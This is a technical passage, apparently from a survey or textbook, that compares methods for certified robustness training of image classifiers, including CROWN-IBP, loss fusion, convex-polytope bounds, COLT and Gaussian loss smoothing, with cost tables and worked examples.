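In the 2018 timings, CROWN took an average of 16.66 seconds per CIFAR-10 image on one core of a 2.0 GHz Intel Skylake processor, for a fully connected network with seven layers of 1,024 neurons. This included a search for the largest radius it could certify. At that speed, one pass over 50,000 training images would take more than nine days. A GPU would be much faster, and training needs bounds at only one radius, but the work would still grow with the number of neurons.

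A program can also compute linear bounds forwards, storing a lower and an upper linear function of the input for every neuron. Each function has D coefficients, where D is the number of perturbed input values, so the time is O(Dr). For a CIFAR-10 image, D is 3,072. The forward method suits networks with few perturbed inputs and many outputs, whereas an image classifier has many perturbed inputs and few outputs.

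In the worked network, forward linear bounds give [−56, 24.29], so the lower bound is no better than with intervals. The forward pass has to fix a lower function for each neuron before it reaches the layers that use that neuron. With slope 0, the lower function for the second unit of the second layer is 0. This function does not depend on the input, so when W₃ combines the unit with the other one, their input terms cannot cancel.

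A hybrid method uses forward linear bounds for the hidden layers and a backward pass for the outputs, with complexity O((D + K)r). It can give tighter output bounds than the forward pass alone, but its complexity still grows with D.

The fourth arrangement is CROWN-IBP, which Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*. It computes the hidden bounds with an interval pass, then runs a single backward pass for the margins, as in the worked example. The interval pass takes O(r) and the backward pass takes O(Kr), so the total is O(Kr).

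| Arrangement | Hidden bounds | Output bounds | Time | Leading factor, CNN-7 on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full CROWN | Backward | Backward | O(Nr) | At most about 230,000 |
| Forward | Forward | Forward | O(Dr) | 3,072 |
| Forward plus backward | Forward | Backward | O((D + K)r) | 3,082 |
| CROWN-IBP | Intervals | Backward | O(Kr) | 10 |

The extra passes of full CROWN do not always tighten the output bounds. In the worked network with slope 0, they would tighten only one hidden interval, from [0, 32] to [0, 24.29]. That unit is already stable, so its lines and the output bounds would stay the same. In deeper networks, though, hidden intervals are often far too wide, and tightening them brings the two lines of an unstable ReLU closer together.

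CROWN-IBP also handles convolutions more easily. Zhang and colleagues explain that full CROWN has to multiply the matrix of one convolution by that of another, and that GPUs had no efficient operation for this in 2019. Existing programs either expanded at least one convolution into a full matrix or used sparse matrices, and both methods were slow. CROWN-IBP starts from the small, fully connected output layer, so it can pass each row of that layer's matrix back through a transposed convolution, the operation backpropagation uses.

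The factor of 10 drops to 9 because the margin of the correct class against itself is always zero. For CNN-7, nine rows take about 1.4 billion multiplications and the interval pass adds 0.3 billion, for a total of about 11 times the arithmetic of an ordinary forward pass. TinyImageNet, with 200 classes, would need 199 rows. Loss fusion, a later technique, avoids this growth by bounding the scalar loss directly, which requires only one row.

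### Mixing interval and linear bounds during training

CROWN-IBP does not use the linear bounds throughout training. Zhang and colleagues compute the certified loss from a weighted average of the two lower bounds on each margin:

$$\underline{m} = (1-\beta)\,\underline{m}_{\text{IBP}} + \beta\,\underline{m}_{\text{CROWN-IBP}}$$

An average of two valid lower bounds is also a valid lower bound, so the loss remains an upper bound on the worst case. During warm-up, ε rises from zero to its target while β normally falls from 1 to 0. The method then becomes plain interval training and no longer runs the backward pass. As in plain interval training, the objective can also include the ordinary loss on unperturbed images.

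Linear bounds are most useful early in training, because a newly initialised network has very loose interval bounds. Loose bounds make the certified loss hard to reduce, and training with interval bounds alone often diverged. Zhang and colleagues tracked the average difference between the two kinds of bound in one MNIST network and one CIFAR-10 network. Linear bounds were much tighter when ε began to rise, but the difference shrank to nearly zero as the networks learned weights that suited interval bounds.

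They also trained eight medium-sized networks on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 with each method. With one common weighting of the ordinary loss, the worst interval-trained network had a certified accuracy of 2.07%, while the worst CROWN-IBP network had 23.34%. The medians were close, at 24.41% for intervals and 25.31% for CROWN-IBP, so CROWN-IBP's main benefit in this comparison was avoiding a failed run.

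By the end of warm-up, the backward pass adds computation but hardly tightens the bound, which is one reason to switch to intervals. Another is that training on linear bounds alone seemed to restrict the network at large radii. Zhang and colleagues trained a four-layer MNIST network with the convex adversarial polytope, an older method that computes linear bounds for every layer, and raised ε from 0 to 0.3 over 60 epochs. The norm of the second layer's weights did not grow and began to fall at around ε = 0.2, while the share of images without a certificate rose. With CROWN-IBP, the norm kept growing and that share did not rise significantly.

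Zhang and colleagues conjecture that linear bounds over-regularise the network by making the weights so small that it can no longer fit the data well. They also point out that the interval computation is equivalent to an ordinary ReLU network of the same depth with two inputs, which may be easier to optimise. Neither explanation is proven. The two methods produce networks with different weight norms, but this doesn't establish that small weights caused the lower certified accuracy.

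A further experiment shows how closely a network adapts to the bounds used in training. Zhang and colleagues trained small networks with interval bounds and then verified them in three ways:

| Dataset and ε | Certified by intervals | Certified by CROWN | Certified by convex adversarial polytope |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 94.17% | 92.95% | 91.10% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 89.32% | 34.74% | 2.23% |
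| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 41.25% | 39.17% | 37.06% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 26.66% | 17.32% | 8.56% |

On most networks CROWN gives much tighter bounds than intervals, but here it certified fewer images at every radius. This can happen because lower lines with a positive slope can allow values that intervals exclude, as in the worked network. The polytope method uses the same lines as Fast-Lin, which gave the widest bounds in that example.

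Zhang and colleagues kept β at 1 throughout training at ε = 2/255 on CIFAR-10 because linear bounds had worked better than intervals there in earlier research. In a much larger search, Kaulen and colleagues tuned the final β automatically and likewise found that higher values worked better at 2/255, but values near zero were essential at 8/255.

The accuracy gained from the extra computation has changed since 2019. Zhang and colleagues compared the methods on a seven-layer network with the same layout as CNN-7, and Mao and colleagues later retrained both with better settings and a complete verifier:

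| Comparison | Dataset and ε | Interval training | CROWN-IBP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 44.81% | 53.97% |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 29.19% | 33.06% |
| Mao and colleagues, 2025 | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 55.99% | 57.11% |
| Mao and colleagues, 2025 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 35.28% | 32.59% |
| Mao and colleagues, 2025 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 19.82% | 22.14% |

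The figures are certified accuracies, and those for 2019 are the best of three weightings of the ordinary loss. Most of CROWN-IBP's advantage on CIFAR-10 disappeared once interval training had better initialisation, batch normalisation and tuning. At 8/255, interval training had the higher accuracy. But the later comparison used CROWN-IBP with loss fusion, so it does not test the original method with one row per margin.

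Kaulen and colleagues ran CROWN-IBP without loss fusion on CIFAR-10 because it generally performed better that way. At 8/255, CROWN-IBP and plain interval training gave the highest certified accuracy among networks with high clean accuracy, although all the methods were close. At 2/255, their search raised CROWN-IBP's clean accuracy nearly 6 percentage points above the best published results, but newer methods that combine intervals with attacks still did better.

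### Training times in 2019 and 2020

In their appendix, Zhang and colleagues list total training times on Nvidia RTX 2080 Ti cards with 11 GB of memory. They used one card for each network except the largest, which they trained on four. For the convex adversarial polytope, they used random projections, which reduce the number of rows by sampling, because only the smallest networks could be trained without them.

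| Dataset | Network | Intervals, seconds | CROWN-IBP, seconds | Ratio | Polytope, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 4 layers | 245 | 371 | 1.5 | 1,708 |
| MNIST | 7 layers | 364 | 954 | 2.6 | 35,518 |
| MNIST | 5 wide layers | 1,032 | 3,649 | 3.5 | 160,794 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 layers | 734 | 1,148 | 1.6 | 2,372 |
| CIFAR-10 | 7 layers | 1,407 | 4,137 | 2.9 | 51,145 |
| CIFAR-10 | 7 layers, largest | 40,496 | 91,288 | 2.3 | not reported |

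CROWN-IBP took about 1.5 to 3.5 times as long as interval training. For the five-layer MNIST network, it took about an hour, while the polytope method took nearly 45 hours. On four cards, the largest CIFAR-10 network took about 25 hours to train with CROWN-IBP and 11 hours with intervals.

These ratios understate the difference between individual steps, because CROWN-IBP runs the backward pass only during warm-up. For their smaller CIFAR-10 networks, Zhang and colleagues describe a schedule of 200 epochs, with ε rising for 120 of them. If the seven-layer network in the fifth row followed this schedule, interval training took about 7 seconds per epoch and the backward pass added about 23 seconds to each warm-up epoch, so a warm-up epoch with CROWN-IBP took roughly four times as long as an epoch of interval training. Counting passes also gives a ratio of about four, since a clean pass, an interval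 pass and nine rows make about 12 ordinary passes, compared with 3 for the clean and interval passes alone.

A year later, Xu and colleagues timed individual epochs with the backward pass, using four GTX 1080 Ti cards. Without loss fusion, CNN-7 took 56.05 seconds per epoch on CIFAR-10, 4.7 times as long as ordinary training and 2.5 times as long as interval training. The slowdown is smaller than one would expect from the number of multiplications, probably because a GPU processes many rows at once more efficiently than a single row. ResNeXt, a more complex network, took 132.70 seconds per epoch, 9 times as long as ordinary training. The other two networks they tested, DenseNet and WideResNet, ran out of memory on CIFAR-10. On TinyImageNet, all four networks ran out of memory even with smaller batches.

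## Loss fusion: removing the dependence on the number of classes

CROWN-IBP's backward pass carries one row per margin, so the computation and memory it needs grow with the number of classes. But training uses the margin bounds only to compute the loss, which is one number per image. Xu and colleagues therefore treated the loss as the network's only output and bounded it directly, a technique they called loss fusion. The backward pass then carries a single row however many classes there are.

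### Bounding a sum of exponentials

Count the margin of the correct class against itself, which is always zero, as one of the K margins. Cross-entropy is then

$$L = \log S, \qquad S = \sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{-m_j}.$$

The logarithm increases with S, so the largest possible loss is the logarithm of the largest possible S. An upper bound on S therefore gives an upper bound on the loss, and taking the logarithm adds no further slack.

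The exponential needs a linear upper bound, as the ReLU did. Its curve bends upwards, so a chord (a straight line joining two points on the curve) lies above the curve between those points. If a margin lies between $l_j$ and $u_j$, then

$$e^{-m_j} \;\le\; e^{-l_j} - s_j\,(m_j - l_j), \qquad s_j = \frac{e^{-l_j} - e^{-u_j}}{u_j - l_j}.$$

The whole computation has five steps:

1. Run an interval pass to get lower and upper bounds for every hidden neuron and every margin.
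2. Compute the chord for each margin and add the chords up. This gives S ≤ c − Σ sⱼmⱼ, where c collects the constants.
3. Write each margin as an affine function of the last hidden layer. The weighted sum of margins then becomes a single row of coefficients.
4. Carry that row back to the input, choosing a line for each unstable ReLU as in CROWN-IBP.
5. Maximise the resulting linear function over the box of allowed inputs and take the logarithm.

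Steps 2 and 3 combine the classes before the row reaches the hidden layers, so the time falls from O(Kr) to O(r), the same order as interval bounds. For CNN-7, the fused bound, including the interval pass, takes about 3 times the arithmetic of an ordinary forward pass, regardless of the number of classes. The row-by-row method takes about 11 times the arithmetic of a forward pass with 10 classes and about 200 times with 200 classes.

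### When the fused bound is tighter

Fusion can also tighten the bound. Theorem 3 of Xu and colleagues states that if both methods use the same bounds $l_j$ and $u_j$ on the margins, and $\overline{S}$ is the fused upper bound on S, then

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L \;\le\; \log \overline{S} \;\le\; \log \sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{-l_j}.$$

The expression on the right is the usual certified loss. It replaces each exponential with its largest value, $e^{-l_j}$, which bounds the curve from above by a horizontal line. The chord meets that line at $m_j = l_j$ and lies below it everywhere else on the interval. Unlike the horizontal line, the chord has a slope, so it preserves how the margin depends on the input, and terms from different classes can cancel.

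A small network with three classes shows the effect. It has one input, a, which can range from −1 to 1, and two hidden ReLUs that output h₁ = 2 + a and h₂ = 2 − a. Both are stable. The margins against the two wrong classes are

$$m_1 = 1.5h_1 + 0.5h_2 - 1 = 3 + a, \qquad m_2 = 0.5h_1 + 1.5h_2 - 2.5 = 1.5 - a.$$

The first margin ranges over [2, 4] and the second over [0.5, 2.5]. The first is lowest at a = −1 and the second at a = 1, so the two worst cases never occur together. The usual loss combines them anyway, which gives 0.555. The true worst loss is 0.485, at a = 1. With the same ranges, the fused bound is also 0.485, because the a terms in the two chords have opposite signs and partly cancel.

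### Why the theorem does not cover actual training

The theorem's assumption usually fails in practice, as Xu and colleagues point out. The program must compute the chords before the backward pass, so it takes $l_j$ and $u_j$ from the interval pass. CROWN-IBP without fusion gets its lower bounds on the margins from the backward pass, and these are often much tighter. The two methods therefore use different margin bounds, and the fused loss can be looser.

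This happens in the example. Interval bounds allow h₁ and h₂ to take any values in [1, 3] independently, so the margins appear to range over [1, 5] and [−0.5, 3.5]. The chords on these wider ranges give

$$S \;\le\; 2.905 - 0.090\,m_1 - 0.405\,m_2 \;=\; 2.027 + 0.314\,a \;\le\; 2.341,$$

and the logarithm of 2.341 is 0.851.

| Method | Margin bounds used | Bound on S | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| True worst case | none | 1.625 | 0.485 |
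| Fused, with exact margin ranges | [2, 4] and [0.5, 2.5] | 1.625 | 0.485 |
| CROWN-IBP, one row per margin | at least 2 and 0.5 | 1.742 | 0.555 |
| Fused, as in practice | [1, 5] and [−0.5, 3.5] | 2.341 | 0.851 |
| Interval bounds only | at least 1 and −0.5 | 3.017 | 1.104 |

Both row-by-row bounds are positive, so they certify this input. The fused bound does not certify it, because only a value below 2 would show that each wrong class's exponential is below 1 and so each margin is positive.

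The fused loss is still lower than the pure interval loss, and it can never be higher if unstable ReLUs use a lower slope of 0. But it grows quickly as the intervals widen, because the chord starts from $e^{-l_j}$. If the interval pass gave [−1, 7] and [−2.5, 5.5] for the same two margins, the fused loss would be 2.27, while the row-by-row loss would stay at 0.555. This growth matters most early in training, when interval bounds are loosest.

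### Training times with and without fusion

Xu and colleagues timed the fused version on the same four GTX 1080 Ti cards and with the same batch sizes as the other methods. The multiples in brackets are relative to the time for ordinary training of the same network.

| Dataset | Network | Without fusion, seconds per epoch | With fusion, seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CNN-7 | 56.05 (4.71×) | 33.40 (2.81×) |
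| CIFAR-10 | DenseNet | out of memory | 90.79 (4.11×) |
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet | out of memory | 74.78 (3.86×) |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNeXt | 132.70 (8.98×) | 55.84 (3.78×) |
| TinyImageNet | CNN-7 | out of memory | 163.29 (2.88×) |
| TinyImageNet | DenseNet | out of memory | 513.96 (3.80×) |
| TinyImageNet | WideResNet | out of memory | 635.50 (4.77×) |
| TinyImageNet | ResNeXt | out of memory | 337.83 (3.65×) |

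With fusion, an epoch takes between 1.5 and 1.8 times as long as one with interval bounds alone, and this ratio barely changes from 10 to 200 classes. On CIFAR-10, fusion cuts the time by a factor of 1.7 for CNN-7 and 2.4 for ResNeXt. These savings are smaller than one would expect from the number of rows, partly because the clean pass and the interval pass remain.

Fusion also lowers memory use, which makes a much larger difference on TinyImageNet. In a second comparison, Xu and colleagues gave each method the largest batch that fitted on the four cards. Without fusion, CNN-7 could then train on TinyImageNet, but only 12 images at a time, and an epoch took 4,344 seconds, 196 times as long as ordinary training. With fusion, 600 images fitted and an epoch took 98 seconds, which was 44 times faster. Fusion made ResNeXt training 47 times faster. DenseNet and WideResNet still could not run without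 fusion.

In 2021, Shi and colleagues measured a similar overhead on a single RTX 2080 Ti. For CNN-7 on CIFAR-10, a warm-up epoch took 78.5 seconds with fused bounds and 54.8 seconds with interval bounds. The backward pass ran for only 80 of the 160 epochs, so it lengthened the whole run by 22%.

### Effects on certified accuracy

In the original experiments, the fused method certified more images than interval training on all eight combinations of dataset and network. The gains were 2.0 to 2.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 and 0.7 to 1.4 points on TinyImageNet. Xu and colleagues also trained a WideResNet on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, at 64 by 64 pixels and ε = 1/255, and certified 8.73% of the images, compared with the 6.13% that Gowal and colleagues reached with interval bounds. But training was long, taking 2,000 epochs for CIFAR-10.

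Shi and colleagues found that, on much shorter schedules, the fused method could certify fewer images than plain interval training. They trained CNN-7 on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, with batch normalisation after every layer for both methods. After 70 epochs, the fused method certified 28.71% of test images and interval training 30.12%. After 160 epochs, the figures were 30.33% and 32.99%. Interval training also certified more images with WideResNet and ResNeXt at both schedule lengths. On TinyImageNet, the fused method was ahead in three of six comparisons.

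These comparisons do not show whether the problem lies in fusion or in linear bounds generally. Shi and colleagues also ran CROWN-IBP on CIFAR-10 both ways, which separates the two:

| ε and setting | Certified without fusion | Certified with fusion |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255, before adding batch normalisation | 31.98% | 23.89% |
| 8/255, after adding batch normalisation | 33.07% | 31.2% |
| 2/255, without the usual switch to intervals | 56.39% | 39.56% |

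Fusion lowered certified accuracy in all three cases. The drop was largest, at nearly 17 points, when training never switched to interval bounds. This fits the explanation that loose interval bounds on the margins inflate the fused loss, because without the switch, training uses that loss until the end. But Shi and colleagues did not test this explanation, and other differences between the two losses could also matter.

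In their 2025 comparison of interval training and fused CROWN-IBP, Mao and colleagues also used three random seeds. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of certified accuracy and compares the two methods' training times. The CIFAR-10 runs at 2/255 and the TinyImageNet runs used an Nvidia L4, and the others used an RTX 2080 Ti.

| Dataset and ε | Interval training | Fused CROWN-IBP | Training time, fused ÷ interval |
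|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 98.25 ± 0.03% | 98.17 ± 0.05% | 2.7 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 93.82 ± 0.10% | 93.84 ± 0.12% | 2.1 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 55.32 ± 0.68% | 56.69 ± 0.58% | 2.3 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 34.99 ± 0.28% | 32.49 ± 0.18% | 1.9 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 19.87 ± 0.19% | 21.69 ± 0.42% | 3.0 |

The time ratios are close to the theoretical estimates of Mao and colleagues, which are 4T for a fused step and 2T for an interval step. The fused method takes about twice the computation or more, and it gains 1.8 points on TinyImageNet but loses 2.5 points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Its gain at 2/255 is less certain because the results varied more between runs, and the MNIST differences are negligible.

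These runs lasted 240 epochs, so a short schedule does not fully explain the result at 8/255. Part of the reason is probably that some improvements to interval training did not help CROWN-IBP. Shi and colleagues found that their new weight initialisation and warm-up penalties made no significant difference to it.

### Loss fusion in current libraries

Xu and colleagues released their code as auto_LiRPA, an open-source library that computes bounds for general networks. According to the library's guide *Reproducing Our NeurIPS 2020 Paper*, the CIFAR-10 training script uses fusion unless the user adds `--no_loss_fusion`. On two GTX 1080 Ti cards, the script can process batches of 256 images with fusion and at most 64 without it. The library's *Examples* page describes fusion as essential for training with linear bounds on TinyImageNet and ImageNet, and gives a speed-up of about 50 times. This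 figure agrees with the factors of 44 and 47 above, which include the effect of larger batches, but it does not apply to CIFAR-10.

CTRAIN, a newer library for training and evaluating certifiably robust networks, builds on auto_LiRPA. The training class in CTRAIN's *CROWN IBP* turns loss fusion on by default. It wraps the network in a module that computes the cross-entropy from an image and its label, so the bounding code can treat the loss as part of the network. The lower-level loss function in CTRAIN's *crown_ibp* uses the row-by-row method unless the caller requests fusion.

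The code in CTRAIN differs from the row-by-row method in three ways:

- It computes upper as well as lower interval bounds on the margins, because a chord needs both ends.
- It mixes two upper bounds on S, one from the backward pass and one from intervals, with weights β and 1 − β. Without fusion, it mixes lower bounds on each margin. When β is practically zero, it skips the backward pass in both cases.
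- It subtracts a constant from the exponents before computing S and adds it back after taking the logarithm. Very loose margin bounds could otherwise produce exponentials too large for the computer to represent.

With fusion on, the function also does not report the share of training images without a certificate, because counting them requires a separate bound on each margin and the fused pass produces only a bound on S.

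## Training with linear bounds in every layer

CROWN-IBP saves time by bounding the hidden layers with intervals. Other methods use linear bounds there too, which usually gives tighter final bounds but takes far more time and memory. Wong and Kolter (2017) introduced one of the earliest, the convex adversarial polytope, in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*. It was the slowest method in the 2019 timings above.

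### The dual bound and its cost

Wong and Kolter confine the output of each unstable ReLU to a triangle, whose sides are CROWN's upper line and its two lower lines, with slopes 0 and 1. Minimising a margin under these constraints is a linear program with a variable for every activation. Solving one for each image and each wrong class at every training step would be far too slow, so they use the dual problem instead. Any permitted values of the dual variables give a valid lower bound on the margin, even if they are not optimal.

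The dual variables follow almost the same equations as backpropagation, so one backward pass gives a bound. One slope per unstable ReLU remains free. Wong and Kolter set it equal to the slope of the upper line, as Fast-Lin does. The bound is then

$$\underline{m} = c_0 - \epsilon\,\|\hat\nu_1\|_1 + \sum_{j \text{ unstable}} l_j\,[\nu_j]_+$$

Here $\hat\nu_1$ has one coefficient per input value, $\nu_j$ is the coefficient at unstable unit j, $l_j$ is the lower bound on that unit's input, and $[\cdot]_+$ replaces negative numbers with zero. The term $c_0$ is the sum of all terms linear in the image and the biases. In the example network from the earlier sections, $\hat\nu_1$ is (7.05, −6.20) and the bound is 6.20 − 2 × 13.25 − 35.88 = −56.18, which matches the Fast-Lin result.

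Each hidden neuron needs bounds of the same form, and computing them takes most of the time. For the linear terms, the program sends only one vector per layer forward through the network. The other two terms contain absolute values or positive parts, so the program has to compute every coefficient separately, sending forward one vector for each input value and one for each unstable ReLU. Wong and Kolter's MNIST network needs 784 vectors for the inputs and up to 4,804 for the ReLUs. CNN-7 on CIFAR-10 would need 3,072 and up to 230,000. A larger network needs more vectors and takes longer to process each one, so the time can grow with the square of the number of hidden units. Full CROWN, which takes O(Nr) time, has the same problem.

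The MNIST network had two convolutional layers and a fully connected layer of 100 units. Training it for 100 epochs took about five hours on one Nvidia Titan X. Wong and Kolter estimated that this required 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary training. They certified 94.18% of test images at ε = 0.1. Few ReLUs remained unstable in the trained network, which tightened the bounds and reduced the number of vectors needed to compute them.

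### Random projections

Wong, Metzen and colleagues (2018), in *Scaling provable adversarial defenses*, made the cost linear by estimating the two expensive terms. They used the Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped distribution with very heavy tails. If you multiply each entry of a vector by an independent Cauchy number and add up the results, the sum is also Cauchy, with a scale equal to the sum of the absolute values of the entries. The median absolute value of many such sums therefore estimates that total:

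$$\|\hat\nu_1\|_1 \approx \text{median}\big(|\hat\nu_1^{\top} R|\big)$$

Each column of R contains independent draws from a Cauchy distribution. For the vector (7.05, −6.20), the median approaches 13.25 as the number of columns grows. The same estimator works for the sum over unstable units, because the positive part of a number is half the sum of the number and its absolute value.

The program sends the random vectors through the network instead of computing $\hat\nu_1$ itself. It usually uses 50 vectors from the input and 50 from each hidden layer, however wide the layers are. The gradient passes back only through the entries that supplied the medians, which also saves memory. In a test with a single convolutional layer on a Titan X, the exact method ran out of memory at around 50,000 hidden units, while the estimate took 0.96 seconds for 4.2 million units.

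The estimate can fall below the true value, so the training loss is no longer a guaranteed upper bound. Wong and colleagues compute the exact bound at test time, when the program does not have to store gradients. They also describe a certificate that holds with high probability, but their example for the MNIST network uses 2,000 random vectors per estimate. Calculating the input term exactly takes only 784 vectors, so the probabilistic certificate makes sense only for larger networks.

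Certified test accuracy on MNIST at ε = 0.1 fell slightly, from 95.52% with exact training to 95.01% with 50 projections. With 10 projections, an epoch took less than a minute on a GTX 1080 Ti and used less than 700 MB of memory.

On CIFAR-10, Wong and colleagues trained three networks with 50 projections:

| Network | Hidden units | Seconds per epoch | Certified, 2/255 | Certified, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
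| Small | 6,244 | 48 | 47.25% | 20.75% |
| Large | 62,464 | 466 | 53.41% | 16.57% |
| Residual | 107,496 | 1,685 | 53.89% | 21.78% |

Ten times as many hidden units took about ten times as long, as expected if training time grows linearly with the number of units. The residual network took longer per unit, and its 60 epochs took 28 hours in total. At 8/255 it certified only one percentage point more than the small network, which trained 35 times faster. Wong and colleagues attribute this to over-regularisation. The certified loss penalises large coefficients so strongly that many filters become exactly zero, so the network does not use its full capacity.

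### COLT: attacking the hidden layers

Balunovic and Vechev (2020), in *Adversarial Training and Provable Defenses*, combined linear bounds with adversarial attacks in a method called COLT, short for convex layerwise adversarial training. It trains the network one layer at a time:

1. A verifier computes a convex region containing every value the current layer can take under the allowed changes to the image.
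2. An attack searches this region for a point that raises the loss.
3. The program updates the later layers to reduce the loss at that point.
4. It then freezes the current layer and moves on to the next.

At the input, the region is the box of allowed images, so this stage is ordinary adversarial training. In deeper layers, the region is a zonotope, the set of points a + Ae with every entry of e between −1 and 1. Neurons that depend on the same entries of e vary together, so the zonotope keeps dependences that a box would lose. The attack is also simple to run, because it can update e by gradient steps and clip each entry to [−1, 1].

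Freezing limits the cost of each update. *Improving the Certified Robustness of Neural Networks via Consistency Regularization* (2020), which reuses the scheme, explains that backpropagation stops at the current layer. The program still has to compute the zonotope, and it has to repeat the training stage for each layer.

The attack may find a point in the zonotope that no allowed image can produce. Training against such a point pushes the network towards more robustness than the guarantee requires. *Adversarial Training and Provable Robustness* (2020) reports that strong hidden-layer attacks are easy to find when the region is loose, and that reducing the loss at those points does not necessarily tighten the region. COLT controls the looseness with several regularisation terms rather than an explicit loss on the bounds.

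On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, COLT reached 60.5% certified accuracy and 78.4% accuracy on clean images. The best competing results at the time were 54.0% and 71.5%. Balunovic and Vechev warn in the instructions published with their code that certifying all 10,000 test images can take several days.

### Linear Bound Propagation

In *Towards Evaluating and Training Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, Lyu, Guo and colleagues (2021) looked for a less demanding version of CROWN. In their tests, CROWN needed more than 12 GB of memory to verify one CIFAR-10 image on a four-layer convolutional network, because it has to store coefficient matrices between pairs of layers. The widest layers of CNN-7 have 65,536 units each, so a full matrix between two of them would take about 17 GB.

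Their relaxed version carries the coefficients back through only a fixed number of layers, then substitutes the linear functions of the input that it has already computed for the layer where it stops. Linear Bound Propagation (LBP) is the version that goes back one layer, which amounts to the forward arrangement described earlier.

Time and memory then grow linearly with the size of the network, but each neuron's two linear functions still have one coefficient per input value. For one image, the functions for one of CNN-7's widest layers would take about 1.6 GB. Lyu and colleagues designed LBP for verification, where that is feasible, but a training step has to process a hundred or more images and store values for the gradients. They also proved that LBP, with suitable lines at each ReLU, is never looser than interval bounds, so it can certify more images than intervals can, even on a network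 trained with intervals.

### Tighter bounds often train worse networks

Wong and Kolter computed interval bounds for a random network in which one output could only vary between 1.81 and 1.85. The bounds were −11.68 and 13.47, so they concluded that interval bounds were of little use for robust classification. A year later, Gowal and colleagues trained networks using interval bounds and outperformed the more sophisticated methods, because the networks adapted to the bounds during training.

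Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues tested this systematically in *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2021) by training the same networks with five kinds of bounds and certifying each network with the bounds used to train it. They measured the tightness of each kind of bound by how many images it certified, across a range of radii, on an MNIST network trained with standard training. Among the five, DeepZ is a zonotope method equivalent to Fast-Lin and to Wong and Kolter's bound. hBox tracks linear relations exactly through affine layers and stable ReLUs but uses an interval at every unstable ReLU. In these experiments, CROWN-IBP keeps its linear bounds throughout training.

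| Bounds | Tightness score | MNIST, 0.1 | MNIST, 0.3 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0.73 | 94.6% | 86.8% | 29.0% |
| hBox | 1.76 | 92.7% | 83.7% | 20.0% |
| CROWN-IBP | 2.15 | 93.4% | 75.4% | 24.3% |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 94.9% | 69.8% | 22.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 94.5% | 70.2% | out of memory |

Interval bounds gave the highest certified accuracy at the larger radii, despite being the loosest. CROWN could not train even a four-layer CIFAR-10 network on an RTX 2080 Ti with 11 GB of memory.

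The CIFAR-10 comparison is not entirely fair. Interval training and CROWN-IBP ran for 3,200 epochs, while DeepZ and hBox ran for 240 and used random projections. On MNIST, however, every method ran for 200 epochs with tuned settings. The 17-point gap between intervals and DeepZ at ε = 0.3 is also far larger than the standard deviation across random seeds, which was about 0.6 points for interval training.

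At ε = 0.1 the pattern mostly disappears. On a fully connected MNIST network, DeepZ certified 92.5%, CROWN 91.6% and intervals 89.5%. Tight bounds can therefore help at small radii, which agrees with the results for CROWN-IBP on CIFAR-10 at 2/255.

### Jumps and sensitivity in the loss

Tighter bounds cannot by themselves cause worse results. If one method's bounds are always at least as tight as another's, they certify at least as many images with the same weights. This includes the weights that give the highest certified accuracy under the looser bounds, so a perfect optimiser could never do worse with the tighter ones. Jovanović and colleagues conclude that gradient descent fails to find good weights, and they identify two reasons.

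With some linear bounds, the loss can jump as the weights change. Consider a network with one input x between −1 and 1, one weight w and the output ReLU(x + w) + 1. When w is between −1 and 0, CROWN's area rule chooses a lower line with slope 0, and the lower bound on the output is 1. When w is slightly above 0, the rule switches to slope 1, and the bound drops to w. The true minimum is 1 in both cases. The gradient doesn't reflect this drop, so a training step can cross it without warning. hBox has similar jumps where a unit changes from unstable to stable, while the bounds from intervals and DeepZ change continuously.

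The other reason is sensitivity, meaning how the output bounds respond to changes in the weights. Jovanović and colleagues moved the first layer's weights a distance δ along the gradient and derived the bounds as functions of δ. Interval bounds are piecewise linear in δ. DeepZ and CROWN use slopes of the form u/(u − l), so their bounds become ratios of polynomials whose degree grows rapidly with depth. For a five-layer network with 400 units per layer, the degree could reach about 10¹². This is a worst case, but it indicates how many local optima the loss might have.

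They also tested the effect of jumps directly by comparing interval bounds loosened by a fixed amount before every ReLU with versions loosened by less but in jumps. At one setting, the continuous version certified 80.0% of MNIST images and the version with the most jumps certified 57.0%, even though its bounds were tighter. With half as much loosening, both certified about 82%, so the harm from jumps depends on the setting.

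Lee and colleagues (2021) also blamed the shape of the loss for this problem. Jovanović and colleagues object that Lee and colleagues' theory assumes a continuous loss, so it does not cover CROWN, CROWN-IBP or hBox. In *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024) combine the two accounts into three faults: discontinuity, sensitivity and non-smoothness (sharp variation in the loss along the path taken by training).

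The linear bounds themselves are difficult to repair. Jovanović and colleagues tried many variants, including CROWN with the lower slope fixed at 1, which removed the switch between slopes but introduced jumps elsewhere and loosened the bounds. None of their variants outperformed interval bounds.

### Smoothing the loss with Gaussian noise

Balauca and colleagues leave the bounds alone and smooth the loss. They replace the loss at the current weights θ with its average over nearby weights:

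$$L_\sigma(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta' \sim \mathcal{N}(\theta,\,\sigma^2 I)}\big[L(\theta')\big]$$

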